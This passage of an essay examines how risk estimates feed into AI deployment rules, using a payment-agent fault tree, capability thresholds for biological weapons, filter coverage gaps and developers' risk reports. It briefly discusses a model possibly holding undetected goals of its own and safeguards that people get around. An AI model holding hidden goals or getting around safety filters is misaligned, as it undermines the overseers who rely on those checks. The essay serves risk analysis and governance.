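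An argument can fail in its theory, in the model built from that theory or in the calculation. If these are adequate with probabilities P(T), P(M | T) and P(C), and calculation errors are independent of the rest, then the probability that the argument is sound, P(A), is their product. The payment company's first fault tree had an adequate theory and correct arithmetic, but its model wrongly treated the checker as independent of the agent. An analyst who had given that assumption a 10% chance of being wrong, and had known that the error would mean 51 wrong payments a year instead of six, would have predicted 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 51 = 10.5 a year.

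One objection is that an error could just as well mean the true probability is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this for estimates in the middle of the range, but an error can raise an estimate of one in a million far more than it can lower it. Another objection is that no argument is ever certain, so the second term never disappears. They reply that a second, independent argument shrinks it. If two analyses of event F each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed with probability 0.0001 and P(F) falls to about 0.0000011. But two teams can make the same mistake, just as two models can. If the probability that both analyses are flawed is 0.5%, P(F) is about 0.000006.

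The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), because nobody knows how likely an event is if the reasoning about it is wrong in some unspecified way. In the example, raising this number from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the answer to 0.001. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is untrustworthy than for replacing it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. With a probability that small, the first term is negligible, and the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

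AI developers have had both kinds of problem. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. If a filter misses a share m of the dangerous requests it checks, and a share s of dangerous requests never reaches it, the overall miss rate is s + (1 − s)m. With m at 0.001 and s at 0.01, that is about 0.011. Testing the filter more thoroughly would have improved the estimate of m, but most of the overall miss rate comes from s.

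In the other case, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This lowers P(A) but does not directly measure how large the risk is.

### Yes-or-no gates

The simplest decision rule is a condition that the system either meets or doesn't. The payment company might refuse to deploy any system in which one failure is enough to send a wrong payment. Its current system breaks this rule because of {D}, and would meet it if staff phoned suppliers before changing an account number. The company can apply the rule without probabilities, but a system that sends 50 wrong payments a year through {A, B, C} would also meet it.

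AI developers use gates based on what a model can do. In the January 2026 white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds then in force. Most relied on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. An exception was the developer Magic, whose threshold included a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Many frameworks also compared each new model with earlier AI instead of with people working without AI, so small increases in risk could each pass while the total grew.

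Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from the model's system card. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the work teams had done with the model would take 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel an idea was.

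Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it, and the quoted passages don't give one. Without a stated cutoff, outsiders can't tell whether the model was close to CB-2 or far below it, and each new model can be a modest improvement on the last until one reaches CB-2. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would catch this in advance.

The yes-or-no result also doesn't show how confident the developer is. All three models have the same official result, but Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5, an earlier model, "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it held the finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

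In practice, Anthropic doesn't rely on the threshold alone. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protective measures for novel weapons with Mythos 5 although the model fell short of CB-2, and proposes formal warning levels below that threshold. Anthropic also tiered access to its November release. Anyone can use Fable, the version with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This reduces exposure to the riskier version without anyone having to settle whether the model is "safe".

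### A gate on a probability

Jackson and colleagues object that a strict capability cutoff treats a model just above it as risky and one just below it as safe. They propose a Bayesian network for each threshold. Analysts would break the threshold's wording into variables, such as how convincing an AI's phishing messages are and how well defenders detect them, and link these to a final node with states such as "low", "high" and "intolerable". They would update the probabilities of those states using test results, incident reports and expert opinion.

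To see how this could work, suppose the network gives a 2% probability that the risk is intolerable, and the developer has agreed to hold back a model if that figure passes 5%. The model then succeeds on a test that it would be four times as likely to pass if the risk were intolerable. The new probability is

0.02 × 4 / (0.02 × 4 + 0.98) ≈ 0.075

so the developer holds the model back. A yes-or-no decision remains, but the cutoff now applies to a probability that moves gradually as evidence arrives.

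The paper uses phishing as an illustration and doesn't propose a definitive threshold. Its evidence for the nodes includes an experiment in which automated phishing messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages from human experts and far above the 12% for traditional attacks. The sample threshold still contains the phrase "rapid or dramatic shift", which is as vague as the wording the paper criticises. The network can't remove that vagueness until somebody defines the states of its final node.

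Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, whose fixed structure they consider hard to update, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. This overstates the contrast between Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks, because the cyber risk models of 2025 used Monte Carlo sampling to pass experts' estimates through a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to keep revising their network's structure as well as its numbers, and that security companies' reports may exaggerate the threats that sell their products.

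### Numerical limits per unit of exposure

A numerical limit sets the highest acceptable probability of a failure for a stated amount of use. For large airliners, the limit is one in 1,000 flight hours for a minor failure condition, one in 100,000 for a major one, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. Regulators derived the last figure from a target for the whole aircraft of one catastrophe from system failures in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe and divided the target equally among them.

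The nuclear industry sets accident limits per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American limits as one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large release of radiation per million. A limit per reactor-year doesn't cap the total risk across all reactors and years. If 100 reactors each just met the core damage limit, there would be a 33% chance of at least one such accident in 40 years.

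The payment company could set limits of ten wrong payments in a million and one emptied account in a billion payments. It would then approve the agent based on the original fault tree's estimate of six wrong payments, but reject it based on the estimate of 51. The estimate for emptied accounts, 0.001 a year, only just meets its limit, so doubling it would put it over.

A limit therefore needs some allowance for error. As Ziosi and colleagues describe, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers to set criteria for accepting risk and to include a safety margin. The margin must cover changes in the model after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. Developers can express a risk estimate as a probability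 distribution, a matrix or a label such as "moderate", so the Code doesn't require numbers.

Choosing the size of a margin is difficult even with numbers. A margin of three would lower the company's limit from ten in a million to 3.3, and the original estimate of six would fail. An estimate of three would pass, but if it were too low by a factor of 8.5, as large an error as the one about the checker, the true figure would be about 25.

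### Weighing harm against benefit

The payment company can also compare what the agent costs with what it saves. If the agent saves $400,000 a year in staff time and causes $90,000 in expected losses, the company gains $310,000. The same comparison applies to each safeguard. If ordinary code that checks payments against purchase orders would stop 80% of the 50 wrong payments from the AI path, it would save $40,000 a year, so it is worth buying at $30,000 a year but not at $60,000.

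British nuclear regulators give safety extra weight in this comparison. Operators must keep reducing risk until the cost of any further reduction would be disproportionate to its benefit, so a company under that rule might have to buy the $60,000 check. Behrens and Özcan note that the regulator therefore has to judge each plant individually, and that fixed numerical limits play a smaller part than in the United States.

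The comparison is least trustworthy when one group gets the benefits and another suffers the harm. The payment company mostly loses its own money, but an AI developer earns the revenue from a model while strangers bear much of the risk of its misuse. Jackson and colleagues warn that people exposed to a risk they didn't choose may be slow to influence those who control it. In the other industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its harms and then set the acceptable level of risk. Anthropic does this weighing itself, and its February 2026 risk report includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a developer of advanced AI, alongside its risk assessments.

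Weighing risks against benefits also requires estimating the expected harm, most of which can come from a rare disaster. If the chance of a $20 million theft were one in 50 a year instead of one in 1,000, the expected loss from theft would be $400,000 a year, which would cancel the entire saving in staff time.

### What each representation supplies to each rule

| | Yes-or-no gate | Numerical limit | Harm against benefit |
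|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean model | Whether a hazard is reachable, and whether one failure is enough | Nothing, unless the hazard is impossible | A list of harms and safeguards, without weights |
| Fault tree | One probability to compare with a cutoff | One estimate per payment, hour or year | Expected loss, if each top event has a cost |
| Probabilistic risk propagation | The chance that the system is over the cutoff | The chance that the true rate exceeds the limit | A full distribution of losses |

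If the limit is ten wrong payments in a million, for example, the fault tree's estimate of six passes. An analyst who accounts for uncertainty about the checker might still find a 30% chance that the true rate is above ten. A company that has set only the limit would still have to decide whether 30% is too much.

### Whether to require numbers

Paté-Cornell argues for numbers because verbal ratings don't allow consistent comparisons and generally don't account for dependence. Both problems appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its claim that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive, undetected goals of its own rests on four supporting claims, each of which uses "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each line of evidence independently halved the odds, the four would reduce them 16-fold, but if all four relied on the same tests, the reduction could be close to twofold.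 The report's wording would be the same in either case. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which could mean a twofold or a hundredfold increase.

The case against numerical risk estimates is strongest where there are few incidents to count, as with loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination and rights violations are also hard to express as estimates. Some developers instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can include reasons that a number would leave out, but it can't rule out risks nobody has thought of, and people may find it too reassuring when the risks are poorly understood.

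A rule that only requires a number is also easy to satisfy. The payment company could report six wrong payments a year by using the checker's record on planted errors, or 51 by using the checker's record on the agent's real errors. A regulator would have to specify how to measure the checker, and that specification is probably more useful than the requirement to report a number.

Numbers don't have to be precise to be useful, though. The company has real data on the checker, whose miss rate is probably between 0.4 and 0.6, so it can report between 41 and 61 wrong payments a year. It can only guess at the probability of the theft, perhaps between one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year. With the other figures unchanged, the total expected loss is between $72,000 and $270,000. The agent saves $400,000, so on expected loss alone the company would deploy it at either end of the range. The daily limit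 on payments would remove most of the uncertainty and would take only a few lines of code.
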